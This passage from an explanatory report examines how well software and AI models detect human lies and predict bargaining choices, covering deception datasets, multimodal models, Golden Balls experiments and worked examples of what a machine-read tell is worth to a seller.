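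*MuDD* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this design to build a dataset with 130 students, each of whom secretly chose a number from 1 to 10. A recorded voice asked about every number twice, in random order, and the students denied them all, including their own. A 10-second pause after each question gave the skin's conductance time to rise and recover. In the paper's examples, the size and shape of the response differ between students, but each student's lie produces a larger fluctuation than the answers just before and after it. Their faces are less consistent, with one changing noticeably and another hardly at all. The researchers therefore trained video and audio models to imitate a model that reads skin conductance, so that a camera or microphone could later be used without the skin sensor.

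Only 2 of each student's 20 answers are lies, so a program that labelled every answer truthful would be 90% accurate on this dataset. A better measure is how often a system correctly identifies the chosen number, which random guessing would get right 10% of the time.

If a seller tried something similar with prices, by mentioning $46,000, $48,000 and $50,000, a reaction that grew with the price would not show where the buyer's limit lies. A higher price is worse news for the buyer whatever their limit is.

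### What the software learns from

Most lie-detection software learns from short clips of people speaking, each with a label of "truthful" or "deceptive". It extracts measurements such as action units, gaze and pitch, and adjusts a classifier until its output matches the labels as often as possible. Researchers then test it on clips they held back. The table lists the main video datasets, with counts from Zhu and colleagues and from *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the last dataset.

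| Dataset | Clips | People | Share deceptive | Who is speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trial | 121 | 56 | 50% | Defendants and witnesses in criminal cases |
| Bag-of-Lies | 325 | 35 | 50% | Volunteers describing pictures |
| MU3D | 320 | 80 | 50% | Volunteers describing people they like or dislike |
| Box of Lies | 1,049 | 26 | 82% | Talk-show host and guests describing hidden objects |
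| DOLOS | 1,675 | 213 | 54% | Public figures telling stories on a British comedy game show |
| T4-Deception | 1,695 | 1,695 | 67% | Game-show contestants claiming to be a particular person |

These collections are very small for training a neural network, which can memorise accidental features of a few hundred clips. They also contain few people. If a defendant appears in four clips and three are in the training data, the network can classify the fourth correctly by recognising the defendant, without having learned anything about lying.

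A more basic flaw in the courtroom dataset is that its labels come from verdicts. Clips from cases that ended in a guilty verdict generally count as deceptive, and those from acquittals or exonerations as truthful. Juries make mistakes, and a guilty defendant can say many true things on the witness stand. The clips also come from different kinds of recording, including testimonies from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and defendants' statements on crime programmes. A network could therefore do well by learning what an exonerated person's interview tends to look like, without learning to detect lies.

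The laboratory datasets have better labels but less realistic lies. For MU3D, researchers asked each volunteer to describe someone they liked and someone they disliked, once truthfully and once while pretending to feel the opposite. Bag-of-Lies volunteers chose whether to describe each picture truthfully. None of them risked losing a deal or going to prison. Game shows add an audience and some competition, but the contestants are there to entertain, and some are professional performers.

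Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, show how much the choice of dataset matters. They trained the same kind of video network separately on courtroom clips and on MU3D clips, then tested each version on held-back clips from its own dataset. The courtroom version was right 82.1% of the time and the MU3D version 54.1%. With 320 clips, guessing could easily produce 54.1%.

Miah and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of lying involved. They say people in court lie without rehearsal and show brief expressions and body movements, whereas MU3D's volunteers can mask such cues. That may be part of the explanation, but the datasets also differ in how much a network can gain by recognising a speaker. Every MU3D volunteer told two truths and two lies, so recognising the person does not help. In the courtroom data, a speaker's clips often share one verdict. The researchers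 balanced truthful and deceptive clips across their training and test groups, but that alone does not keep all of a speaker's clips in one group. The 82% may therefore partly reflect how well the network recognised people and settings.

Off-the-shelf models not trained on the courtroom clips did much worse. Two video-capable models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL, scored 52% and 51% from the picture alone. Miah and colleagues partly blame the small number of frames these models sample, which means they can miss quick movements. They also found that LLaVA-NeXT-Video described one speaker as making "minimal hand gestures" when human coders had recorded complex hand movements.

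### What happens on unfamiliar recordings?

Competitions are a tougher test because the organisers decide which recordings teams may train on. In SVC 2025, teams trained on the courtroom, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D clips, and the first-stage test used Box of Lies. Twenty-one teams submitted final results, and the best scored 62.4%. For SVC 2026, Zhu and colleagues added Box of Lies to the training data and used 382 game-show clips from DOLOS for the first-stage test. The top three final scores were 71.35%, 57.62% and 57.22%. In both years, the final scores come from a second stage whose recordings the organisers do not name, so the scores may not reflect performance on those game shows.

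The competition runner-up's accuracy looks slightly better than the human baseline, but its F1 score, which depends on finding lies without flagging honest people, was only 7.69 out of 100. The two scores imply that in every 1,000 clips, the system correctly flagged only about 18 lies, correctly cleared about 558 truthful clips and got the other 424 wrong. A program that called everyone truthful would have got at least 558 right. A seller using the runner-up's system would see almost every buyer labelled honest.

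The winning system detected lies with an F1 score of 63.9, which implies it correctly flagged about 250 lies in every 1,000 clips. But one good result among 18 teams is less reassuring than several would be, especially when the next two systems barely detected any lies.

General-purpose models can also be heavily biased towards one answer. In *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies in which an older Gemini model, 1.5 Flash, judged recordings of people. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about the speakers' feelings about their friends, most of which it judged truthful. In interviews about cheating, it classified more than three-quarters of the interviewees as liars. With a realistic share of cheaters, its accuracy on one set of interviews fell to about 16%, although people judge those interviews with over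 70% accuracy.

### The models of 2026

Several newer systems are built by training a multimodal language model, which can process video, sound and text, to explain its verdict. Huang and colleagues' DecepGPT produces a short report listing visual cues, vocal cues, its reasoning and a verdict. Other AI models drafted its training examples by describing each clip and writing out the reasoning, and human reviewers corrected the mistakes. *DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses similar examples and then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct verdicts and for evidence that matches the reference description. *ThinkDeception* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning, but starts with easy cases and moves on to liars whose face and voice show no obvious signs.

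All three papers include cross-domain tests, which use data not used in training. DecepGPT and DeceptionX trained on two of the DOLOS, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D datasets and tested on the third, repeating this so that each dataset was the test set once. ThinkDeception trained on DOLOS and a set of simulated interviews called MDPE, then tested on the courtroom clips and Box of Lies. PECL, an audio-visual network from 2023, is included for comparison.

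| System | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| PECL | 55–65% | 51–55% |
| DeceptionX | 61–70% | 56–58% |
| DecepGPT | 61–73% | 57–63% |
| ThinkDeception | 77–78% | 69–71% |

ThinkDeception has the best results of these, but its scores on the two unfamiliar datasets are hard to interpret. In the full Box of Lies dataset, 82% of the statements are lies, so a program that always answered "deceptive" would score higher than ThinkDeception's 69.4%. Its 71.2% on the courtroom clips is more impressive because they are evenly split between lies and truth, but the labels still come from verdicts. With only 121 clips, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

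The T4-Deception dataset has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues built it from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of the television show *To Tell the Truth*. Three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying, so always answering "deceptive" would be right about 67% of the time. DecepGPT averaged 62.6% when trained and tested on the same country and 57.7% when tested on a different one. The clips average less than four seconds, so they contain little evidence to judge.

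Software that is 60% accurate on unfamiliar people is of limited use to a negotiator. Suppose 20 of every 100 buyers lie about their budget, and the software correctly classifies 60% of the liars and 60% of the honest buyers. It would flag 12 liars and 32 honest buyers as lying, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

The written explanations can make the verdicts seem more dependable than they are. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MU3D, DeceptionX's descriptions of visual and vocal cues scored about 79% for how well they matched the reference descriptions, but its verdicts were right only 61% of the time. The model can describe what a person did fairly well and still be wrong about whether that person was lying. ThinkDeception's sample report treats a smile without raised cheeks as a "fake smile" and counts frequent looking away as suspicious. But most of the winning judo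 fighters in studies reviewed by Barrett and colleagues did not raise their cheeks either, and looking away has almost no link with lying.

### Words, context and what people leave out

Words are often a better guide than behaviour. On MU3D, Miah and colleagues scored 54.1% using video, while a language model trained on the transcripts scored 67.9%. On the courtroom data, GPT-4o scored 79.6% using transcripts and a few labelled examples. But that dataset includes famous trials, such as that of Jodi Arias, an American convicted of murder in 2013, so the model's training data may have included some of the verdicts. On MU3D, which has no famous cases, GPT-4o scored 55.7%.

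Text classifiers can also learn accidental patterns. Their highest score in the study, 92%, was on hotel reviews. The truthful reviews came from sites such as TripAdvisor, while paid writers invented the deceptive ones, which were unusually similar to one another and therefore easier to spot. A classifier that has learned how paid reviewers write may not be able to detect a buyer lying about a budget.

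The language models' explanations show that they relied on rules that are too simple. Llama 3.1 cited vagueness in 16 of its MU3D judgments, labeled every one of those speakers deceptive, and was wrong about 11 of them. One truthful speaker had said that friends stopped seeing someone because of "that whole reason", without explaining what it was. People often talk like that about someone they dislike. The models also treated "um" and "uh" as signs of lying, though honest people hesitate too.

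For detecting lies, knowing what was said earlier can matter far more than seeing the speaker. In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on videos of Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their roles and mislead the others. The labels for true and false statements are unusually good because the rules and a record of each player's actions show what the speaker knew. A statement counts as false only if it contradicts that knowledge, and guesses, questions and opinions count as neutral.

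The researchers tested how GPT-4o mini performed with different information. Given the transcript of the conversation so far, it correctly labelled 39.4% of the statements that were definitely true or false, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels (true, false and neutral). Without the earlier conversation, accuracy fell to 13.4%, mainly because the model labelled so many statements neutral. Adding one video frame to the transcript left accuracy almost unchanged at 38.6% and slightly improved a broader score that also counts neutral statements. Adding three frames lowered accuracy to 35.4%. When Kang and colleagues had the model describe the speaker's face before deciding, the broader score again rose, but the model got worse at telling true statements from false ones. Giving it a running record of what each player knew and had claimed improved both measures.

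Negotiators also face people who hide something without saying anything false. *What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces InfoCon, a benchmark for this. It has 29,480 clips of up to 12 seconds from scripted films and Werewolf games, sorted into six categories: full disclosure, withholding, accidental leakage, fabrication, evasion and denial of an accusation. In an 11-second clip from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky truthfully tells Rawdon that she has something to sell that he will want to buy, but she doesn't say what it is or why it matters. A viewer who has seen only that clip cannot tell that she is hiding anything sensitive.

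Training on the clips improved most results but made withholding harder to detect. The best model, a version of Qwen3-Omni, found 46.9% of withholding cases before training and 16.3% afterwards. It used the label less often after training, but was right 60.5% of the time when it did, up from 24.2%. The trained model found none of the accidental leaks, though these were rare in the training data. A buyer who truthfully says "we have other quotes" but omits that they are all higher is withholding in this sense, and the model would usually miss it.

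Training on InfoCon also raised Qwen3-Omni's score on courtroom clips from 52.9% to 62.0%, even though neither version had been trained on such clips. This suggests that the model learned something useful beyond films and games, but the courtroom labels make it hard to tell what.

### Will more signals and larger models solve the problem?

Optimists have a reasonable argument that weak cues can add up. If liars are slightly tenser in the voice, slightly less detailed in their answers and slightly stiller in the face, a system that combines these signs should beat any one of them. Under simple statistical assumptions, with each cue separating liars from truth-tellers by the typical tenth of a standard deviation and *n* cues that are independent of one another, the best possible accuracy on an even mix of truths and lies is:

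accuracy = Φ(0.05 × √n)

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. One cue gives 52%, 25 cues give 60%, and 100 give 69%. Reaching 80% would take nearly 300. A system with stronger cues would need fewer of them, but real cues overlap, because nervousness can affect the voice, movement and sweating at once.

Adding channels sometimes lowers a network's score. One of Miah and colleagues' networks scored 64.1% on MU3D from text alone and 60.4% with sound and video added. On the courtroom clips, adding text and sound to video raised the score only from 82.1% to 83.5%. With so little training data, an extra channel can give a network more accidental patterns to learn without adding much information about lying.

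The evidence for larger models is also mixed. Song and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen without special training, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and both averaged about 49% across four datasets. Training raised the smaller model's average to 74%. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro without special training and got 62% on DOLOS, 53% on Bag-of-Lies and 52% on MU3D, while their own much smaller trained model did better on all three. None of these studies tested the strongest models available by the end of 2026, which may do better, particularly on words and long conversations.

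Accuracy on unfamiliar recordings has improved. On the same three transfer tests, PECL averaged 53.7%, DeceptionX 57.0% and DecepGPT 60.1%. But accuracy on familiar recordings rose as well, so the gap remains: DecepGPT lost about 6 points when it moved to a new dataset, much as PECL had. All of these tests use recordings from courtrooms, laboratories or entertainment such as game shows. They do not show that a system can judge a buyer who has spent years learning to bluff and is speaking over a poor video connection.

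More powerful models may be more useful if they also have more facts. To label InfoCon, Bian and colleagues gave AI models the whole film or game, along with the script or a record of the players' roles. Human annotators with the same material agreed with the labels 86% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. The trained Qwen3-Omni chose among the same six categories from the clip alone and matched the labels only 53% of the time. The bakery's seller could therefore do better to use AI to check what similar ovens have sold for than to analyse the buyer's face.

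## Can machines predict what a bargainer will accept or do?

Software trained on past buyers' decisions can predict directly whether the bakery's buyer will pay $48,000, without first working out whether the buyer is lying or what the buyer feels. Past decisions are also much more dependable training labels than court verdicts.

The size of the bakery and the buyer's earlier offers may predict the decision better than the buyer's face does. A good score is therefore easy to misread, since much of it may come from facts the seller already had. The software also has to predict better than a program that always picks the more common outcome.

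### Split or steal

One of the most detailed tests uses the British television show *Golden Balls*, which ran from 2007 to 2009. In the last round, two contestants talk for about 20 seconds and then each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the prize. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never pays less than splitting. Almost all contestants say they will split, but 46% steal. The prize averages more than £13,000, so contestants have far more reason to be convincing than a volunteer describing a picture in a laboratory.

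Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed these conversations to 615 people. Each person watched 20 clips, estimated the chance that one of the contestants would steal, and could earn a $5 bonus for accuracy. They were right 53.5% of the time, with an AUC of 0.53, which is about as poorly as people usually detect lies. Some viewers learned after each guess what the contestant had chosen, but this did not help. Another 240 people watched with the sound off and did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. The first group's slight edge over chance therefore seems to have come from what the contestants said or how they sounded.

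Serra-Garcia and Gneezy then trained an algorithm on 302 of their 430 contestants and tested it on the other 128. It combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It was right 65.6% of the time, with an AUC of 0.71, and did better than about nine in ten viewers.

The improvement is smaller than the comparison with viewers suggests. Since 43% of the contestants in the test group stole, always guessing "split" would have been right 57% of the time. The algorithm correctly predicted the choices of about 84 of the 128 contestants, compared with about 73 for always guessing "split".

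### What the algorithm used

The algorithm used much more than faces. Commercial software called FaceReader scored each contestant's expressions for six emotions and tracked their gaze and eyebrows, although on average it could read only 56% of the frames. Another program measured the pitch and loudness of their voices. The researchers added the number of words each contestant said, how positive those words were, and whether the contestant had promised to split, which people had coded by hand for an earlier study. They also included each contestant's age and gender and the size of the prize.

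The appendix to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's 2023 working paper of the same title ranks these inputs by how much each reduced the model's errors in training. The prize scored highest (8.4), followed by loudness (7.9), FaceReader's sadness score (7.7), the positivity of the words (7.1) and how often the contestant looked left (7.0). Age scored 6.0 and explicit promises 5.7.

Some of these inputs are doubtful as tells. Image quality scored 6.9, more than age, but a contestant can't reveal a plan through the sharpness of the picture. Looking left might partly reflect which side of the table a contestant sat on. The sadness score is also hard to interpret. Contestants who looked sadder stole slightly more often, but once the other inputs were taken into account, a higher sadness score made the model more likely to predict splitting.

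On average, contestants who split were about 38 years old, and those who stole were about 34. Splitters made roughly twice as many explicit, unconditional promises to split. Anyone can make such a promise and nobody enforces it, but many people seem reluctant to break one outright. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite earlier research on the show that found contestants were more likely to steal if they had made statements they could later defend as true. For example, a contestant can say "I'd love us both to go home happy" without promising to split.

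FaceReader's six emotion scores differed much less between splitters and stealers, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Its measure of arousal, which reflects how active the face is, averaged 0.524 for splitters and 0.521 for stealers, so visible nerves would have done little to identify the contestants who were about to steal.

The appendix reports no version of the algorithm trained on the face or voice alone, so it is unclear how much they added. But a simpler model that kept only five of the inputs had an AUC of 0.70, almost the same as the full algorithm's, with a margin of error from 0.60 to 0.79. The five inputs were age, two kinds of promise, the happiness score and looking left. Anyone who knew the contestant's age and listened to the conversation would have three of the five.

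Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they don't know whether the model would do as well on another show, or in other recorded conversations where people have a reason to lie. No such replication appears to have come out by late 2026. The contestants also chose between two fixed options within moments of the conversation, whereas a buyer can ask for a discount, consult a colleague or wait a month.

### A warning before or after the clip

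A prediction is useful to a negotiator only if the negotiator heeds it. In a second experiment, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed the same 20 clips to 597 new people. One group saw no warnings. The other two saw warnings on four of the clips, two where the algorithm gave the contestant a very high chance of stealing and two where it gave a very low chance. Three of the four warnings were right, though the viewers did not know this. One of these two groups saw each warning before the clip, and the other saw it afterwards, just before giving their estimate.

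| | No warnings | Warning before the clip | Warning after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very low" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very high" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct guesses, "very low" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct guesses, "very high" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |

The early warnings moved people's estimates far more than the late ones did, although both groups had the same information by the time they answered. The early warnings also made people's guesses about the flagged clips more accurate, while the late warnings had no clear effect on accuracy. Part of the early group's advantage was probably luck, since its members also did about three points better on clips without a warning.

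Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Of the people who saw warnings first, 71% said they had followed the algorithm or combined its advice with their own view. In the other group, 35% said so, and 40% said they had relied on their own judgment alone. Both groups spent about the same time on each clip, so those who saw warnings first were not simply saving effort.

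In sales software, a note such as "likely to walk away" may influence a seller more if it appears before a call than halfway through. It could also do more harm when it is wrong, because the seller may then take an ordinary pause for reluctance. Across all the test clips that qualified for a warning, the algorithm was correct for 79% of those it rated very unlikely to steal but only 64% of those it rated very likely.

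### Faces in bargaining and sharing games

The ultimatum game is closer to haggling. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Rossi, Fasel and Sanfey (*Inscrutable games?*, 2011) filmed 60 people playing it and measured head movements and 12 facial action units between each offer and the reply. From 376 such recordings, their software correctly predicted acceptance or rejection 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They tested it on people whose recordings it had not trained on.

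Accuracy rose to 78% when they trained separate models for fair offers, which they defined as more than $3, and unfair ones. But part of that gain may come from the offer itself. As a made-up example, suppose half of all offers are fair, and people accept 90% of the fair offers and reject 60% of the unfair ones. Predicting "accept" for every fair offer and "reject" for every unfair one would be right 75% of the time without a camera. The person making an offer always knows how generous it is, so a face reader should be judged by how much it improves on predictions from the offer alone. The poster on this study doesn't report the accuracy of those predictions.

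Researchers have also studied smiles in the trust game, where one player hands over money, the amount grows, and the other player decides how much to return. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite a study by Centorrino and colleagues in which smiles that viewers rated as genuine attracted trust and were associated with better opportunities to earn money. This is modest evidence of an honest signal, because it concerns viewers' ratings rather than software.

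Othman, Saxen and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Group Contribution Behaviour in a Public Goods Game from Face-to-Face Communication*, tried to predict what whole groups would do. Groups of four students talked by video for three minutes, then played a game in which each could keep their money or put it into a shared pot. The pot grew and everyone received an equal share, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed, but each student earned the most by holding back. Software measured facial movements and head position during the talk and used them to predict whether the group would contribute everything in the final round.

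Models that used the later parts of the conversation were right about 70% of the time on average. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 64.5% of the time, so the facial data added about seven correct predictions among the 127 groups. Models that used the beginning of the conversation did slightly worse, and their advantage over the simple guess could have been due to chance. Head position was the most informative measurement. Othman and colleagues suggest that it may show when someone has lost interest.

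They also analysed what the students said and found that groups that specifically discussed the end of the game contributed significantly more. A listener could notice this discussion without software, and it may help explain why the last part of the video seemed more useful than the first.

In a repeated game, one player's facial expressions can also help predict what the other player will do. Hoegen, Stratou and Gratch (2017), in *Incorporating Emotion Perception into Opponent Modeling for Social Dilemmas*, had pairs of people play ten rounds of a game modelled on *Golden Balls*, with lottery tickets as the prize. The players could see each other by webcam but could not talk. Their model predicted a player's next choice from the earlier rounds and from the other player's facial expressions in the six seconds after the last result. Adding the facial expressions improved the predictions.

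A facial expression used in this way influences the other side rather than acting as a tell. Hoegen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated more with a computer character that looked guilty after exploiting them than with one that smiled. A seller who grins at a concession may similarly make the next one less likely, and software that monitored only the buyer would miss the reason. Hoegen and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of such games that found a real tell. Players who smiled more were more likely to be exploited, because smiling went with a willingness to cooperate.

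### Predicting a failed deal from the offers

The offers themselves are some of the best clues to whether a deal will fail. In *Using Machine Learning to Understand Bargaining Experiments* (2020), Camerer, Chen and colleagues repeated in Taiwan an experiment that Camerer, Nave and Smith first ran in California. Two players had 10 seconds to agree on how to divide an amount between $1 and $6, which only one of them knew. Both could change their offers at any time by clicking on a scale, and neither got anything if they didn't agree in time. In the California sessions, players reached a deal in 61% of rounds, and did so more often when the amount was larger.

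As in Myerson's example, even rational players would sometimes fail to agree in this game. In one solution that Camerer and colleagues work out, a player who truthfully reports $4 always gets a deal, pays the other player $2 and keeps $2. A player who reports $3 offers only $1.50, and the deal goes through four times in five. Someone who has $4 but reports $3 would then keep $2.50 four times in five, which also averages $2. The failed deals make a report of a small amount believable, because if such reports always led to a deal, a player with more money would earn more by lying than by telling the truth.

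The researchers used a model to predict the failures from 35 measurements of the bargaining, such as the gap between the two positions, the time since either player last moved and who moved first. They trained it on seven sessions at a time and tested it on the eighth. The model did better than guessing at every point from one second to eight, and it improved as the deadline approached. Failure was more likely when the gap was wide, and a deal was more likely when the informed player's current offer was higher. The opening positions still helped predict the outcome near the end, even after the model had taken the current offers into account.

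In the California data, these measurements predicted failure about as well as the hidden amount did, so even a tell that revealed the amount exactly would not have predicted failure much better than a record of the offers. Combining the offers with the amount improved predictions in California, but in Taiwan the improvement over the offers alone was too small to be sure of. Camerer and colleagues describe even the combined results as modest and suggest adding players' words, voices and bodily signals. Those signals would be useful only if they improved on predictions from the offers, which both sides already know.

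### Working out what the other side wants

Most deals involve more than a price. The oven's buyer may also care about the delivery date and the length of the warranty, and the seller would like to know which matters more. Software can try to work this out from the buyer's reactions to a series of offers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer is equally likely to care most about delivery or the warranty. Buyers smile at 60% of improvements in whatever they care about most, and at 40% of other improvements. If the buyer smiles when the seller offers earlier delivery, the chance that delivery matters most rises from 50% to 60%. If the buyer smiles at each of three improvements in delivery, the chance rises to 77%, provided the smiles are independent.

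A negotiation may include many such reactions, but a buyer who smiles at everything out of politeness would also smile those three times. The software needs to learn how this buyer usually reacts and then compare the reactions to delivery with those to the warranty.

Hoegen and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Park and colleagues, that predicted whether people would accept or reject offers in a negotiation over several issues. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) tests whether adapting a robot's reading of expressions to each person changes the outcome of a negotiation. In the experiment, 66 students at Özyeğin University in Türkiye negotiated with a small humanoid robot while a webcam recorded their faces. Each side knew only its own preferences. The students' screen showed the utility of the current offer, a score for how good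 an agreement is for one party.

That is a harder test than labelling expressions correctly, because the robot also learns from the students' offers. When a buyer gives up $500 to get the oven a week earlier, the offer reveals more about how much they value early delivery than a smile could.

### Tests closer to real sales

The closest work to an ordinary sales call is a project in Magdeburg, Germany, called *The Impact of AI-Powered Lie Detection in Negotiations*, which studies deception in virtual sales meetings. It combines software that analyses video and sound with economic experiments in which people have money at stake.

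In an earlier experiment from the same group, a camera recorded participants who had an incentive to lie, but the experimenter did not watch. *Experimental economics for machine learning* (Bershadskyy, 2024) reports that a lie-detection model trained on the recordings was 67% accurate. How impressive that is depends on how many participants lied.

The project then studied buyers and sellers. The *Buyer-Seller-Deception-Game dataset* contains 500 videos of online conversations in which the seller knows the colour of a card, which represents a product's quality. The seller can earn money by misleading the buyer, and the buyer earns money by spotting the deception. Because the card's colour is on record, the researchers know which sellers lied. *Lie Against AI* (Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues, 2025) used a game of this kind to train a lie-detection algorithm and study the economic effects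 of using it. A journal published the study in May 2026.

These recordings are more relevant to a sales call than courtroom clips or game shows are, but the game is still much simpler than a sale. The stakes are low, and the seller hides only one yes-or-no fact. A real seller might exaggerate how reliable an oven is without being sure of the truth. The game also tests whether software can catch a seller's lie, which is a different task from predicting what a buyer will accept.

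There appears to be no published field test of whether software can predict the decisions of real buyers and sellers from their faces, voices or pulses. A convincing test would record actual negotiations, make each prediction before the outcome was known, and compare it with a prediction based only on the offers, the words and the facts of the deal. In its description of the Magdeburg project, which it funds, the German research foundation DFG lists how lie-detection AI affects behaviour in negotiations among the questions that nobody can yet answer properly. The DFG also asks whether vital signs and hand gestures would help, and whether people would distrust the software too much to use it. Bershadskyy, who leads the project, reports that the DFG has renewed it for three more years.

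## How much is a machine-read tell worth in a negotiation?

Even if a machine-read tell is more accurate than guessing, it is worth something to a negotiator only if it changes what they offer or accept and the gains from those changes outweigh the losses.

### One price, two kinds of buyer

Suppose a seller has a second-hand mixer that will be scrapped for nothing if it doesn't sell. Half of the possible buyers value it at $100 and half at $60, but the seller doesn't know which kind of buyer they are facing. The seller names one price, and the buyer pays it or leaves. At $60 everyone buys, so the seller earns $60. At $100 only half of them buy, so the seller earns $50 on average. Without a tell, the best price is $60.

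Now suppose software labels each buyer "high" or "low" and is right with probability *q*, whichever kind of buyer it is. Half of all buyers get each label. Among those with the "high" label, a share *q* really do value the mixer at $100, so charging them $100 earns 100*q* on average. This beats a certain $60 only if *q* is above 0.6. For buyers with the "low" label, $60 is still the best price. Once *q* is above 0.6, then:

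average revenue = ½ × 100*q* + ½ × 60 = 50*q* + 30

Below 0.6, the seller does best to ignore the label.

At *q* = 0.656, the accuracy of the *Golden Balls* algorithm, the seller earns $62.80, which is $2.80 more than without the software. Buyers lose much more, an average of $13.12 each. Without the software, buyers who value the mixer at $100 pay $60 and are $40 better off, which averages $20 across all buyers. With it, only the 34.4% of these $100 buyers who are mislabeled still pay $60, and the average across all buyers falls to $6.88.

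The software also mislabels 34.4% of the buyers who value the mixer at $60. These mislabeled buyers, 17.2% of all buyers, hear a price of $100 and leave. Each lost sale destroys $60 of value, which averages $10.32 across all buyers. The seller therefore gains an average of $2.80 per buyer while buyers lose $13.12, and the lost sales account for the difference.

| Labels that are right | Seller's revenue | Average buyer's gain | Value lost |
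|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or fewer (seller ignores them) | $60.00 | $20.00 | $0 |
| 65.6% | $62.80 | $6.88 | $10.32 |
| 80% | $70.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| 90% | $75.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 100% | $80.00 | $0 | $0 |

The waste is greatest when the software is only just accurate enough to be worth using. If it is less accurate than that, a seller who trusts it earns less than one who ignores it. With labels that are right 55% of the time, charging by the label earns $57.50, which is $2.50 less than charging everyone $60.

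The threshold is 0.6 because the lower value, $60, is 60% of the higher value, $100. If the buyers valued the mixer at $100 and $90, the labels would have to be right more than 90% of the time. If they valued it at $100 and $50, any label better than guessing would help, because the seller would earn the same from either price without a tell. So a tell is most useful to a seller who otherwise has little reason to prefer one price over the other.

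Software with lower average accuracy can also be useful if it reports how confident it is in each reading. Suppose its confident readings, which cover one buyer in ten, are right 90% of the time, and the rest are no better than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy is only 54%, but a seller who acts only on the confident readings gains $1.50 per buyer.

### Haggling

In practice, the seller can lower the price after a refusal, which recovers many of the lost sales but also makes the tell less valuable. Suppose the seller always drops to $60 if a buyer refuses the first price, and waiting for the second offer reduces each side's gain from the deal by 10%. A buyer who values the mixer at $100 would gain the equivalent of $36 by waiting, so they won't pay more than $64 now.

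The seller can therefore ask only $64 when the label is "high". At 65.6% accuracy, 65.6% of these buyers pay $64, and the others pay $60 later, which is worth $54 to the seller because of the delay. The average is $60.56. Only half of all buyers get the "high" label, so the seller's gain from the software is $0.28 per buyer. That is a tenth of what it was, so a tell is worth more to a seller who can credibly refuse to haggle. The value lost also falls, from $10.32 to about $1.

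Daley and Green found a similar limit in a more general model in *Bargaining and News* (2020). In their model, a buyer makes frequent offers to a seller with private information, while news about the seller's type gradually arrives. The buyer gains nothing from the ability to negotiate a better price. The buyer sometimes makes offers that would lose money if accepted, because a refusal reveals something useful. Readings from the seller's face might play the same role as the news, although the model assumes that the news is real information.

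Ding and Lehrer tested this model in the laboratory in *Waiting for the Right Offer*. News made buyers less likely to lose money when trading with low-quality sellers, but it did not make trading more efficient, and buyers tended to put off deals to wait for more news. A tell may therefore be more useful for avoiding a bad deal than for getting a better price.

### Many readings and many deals

The software can read the same buyer many times during a long call. If it makes three independent readings, each right 65.6% of the time, the majority reading will be right about 73% of the time. In the original example without haggling, this raises the seller's gain from $2.80 to about $6.30.

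But a buyer who naturally looks tense will probably look tense in all three readings. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of overlapping sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In a simple case, where *n* equally precise estimates all have the same correlation *r* between their errors, the equivalent number is:

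independent estimates = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten readings are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of readings is ever worth more than two.

A gain of $2.80 per buyer adds up to $28,000 over 10,000 different buyers, and good and bad luck largely cancel out. Luck matters far more in a single deal, where the seller using the software earns $100, $60 or nothing. The margin of error on the seller's average income shrinks to $2.80 only after about 560 buyers. A dealer who sees 100 buyers a year would therefore need more than five years to find out whether the software works.

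### A robot that adapts to each face

*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin and colleagues, November 2026), the Turkish robot experiment, provides the best direct evidence that reading faces changes what a bargainer gets. Its 66 participants each bargained twice with the robot about a shared holiday, with ten minutes to agree on the destination, accommodation, activities and season. Utility ran from 0 to 1, and both sides got 0 if they failed to agree.

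In one session, the robot used a general-purpose face reader called FaceChannel, which treated everyone alike. In the other, it used a system called CLIFER, which had already trained on the participant's face during a six-minute practice negotiation and kept adapting. About half of the participants met each version first. Both versions used the same rule to turn a face into a bargaining position:

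1. The software estimates valence and arousal, then expresses each as a distance above or below the participant's own running average.
2. It compares the new pair of numbers with the previous pair. If the changes in valence and arousal add up to zero or more, the signal is positive. Otherwise it is negative.
3. To find the signal's size, it treats each pair as an arrow on a graph. It measures how far the arrow has turned, as a share of a half-circle, and how much its length has changed, divided by √2. It squares these two numbers, adds them and takes the square root, up to a maximum of 1.
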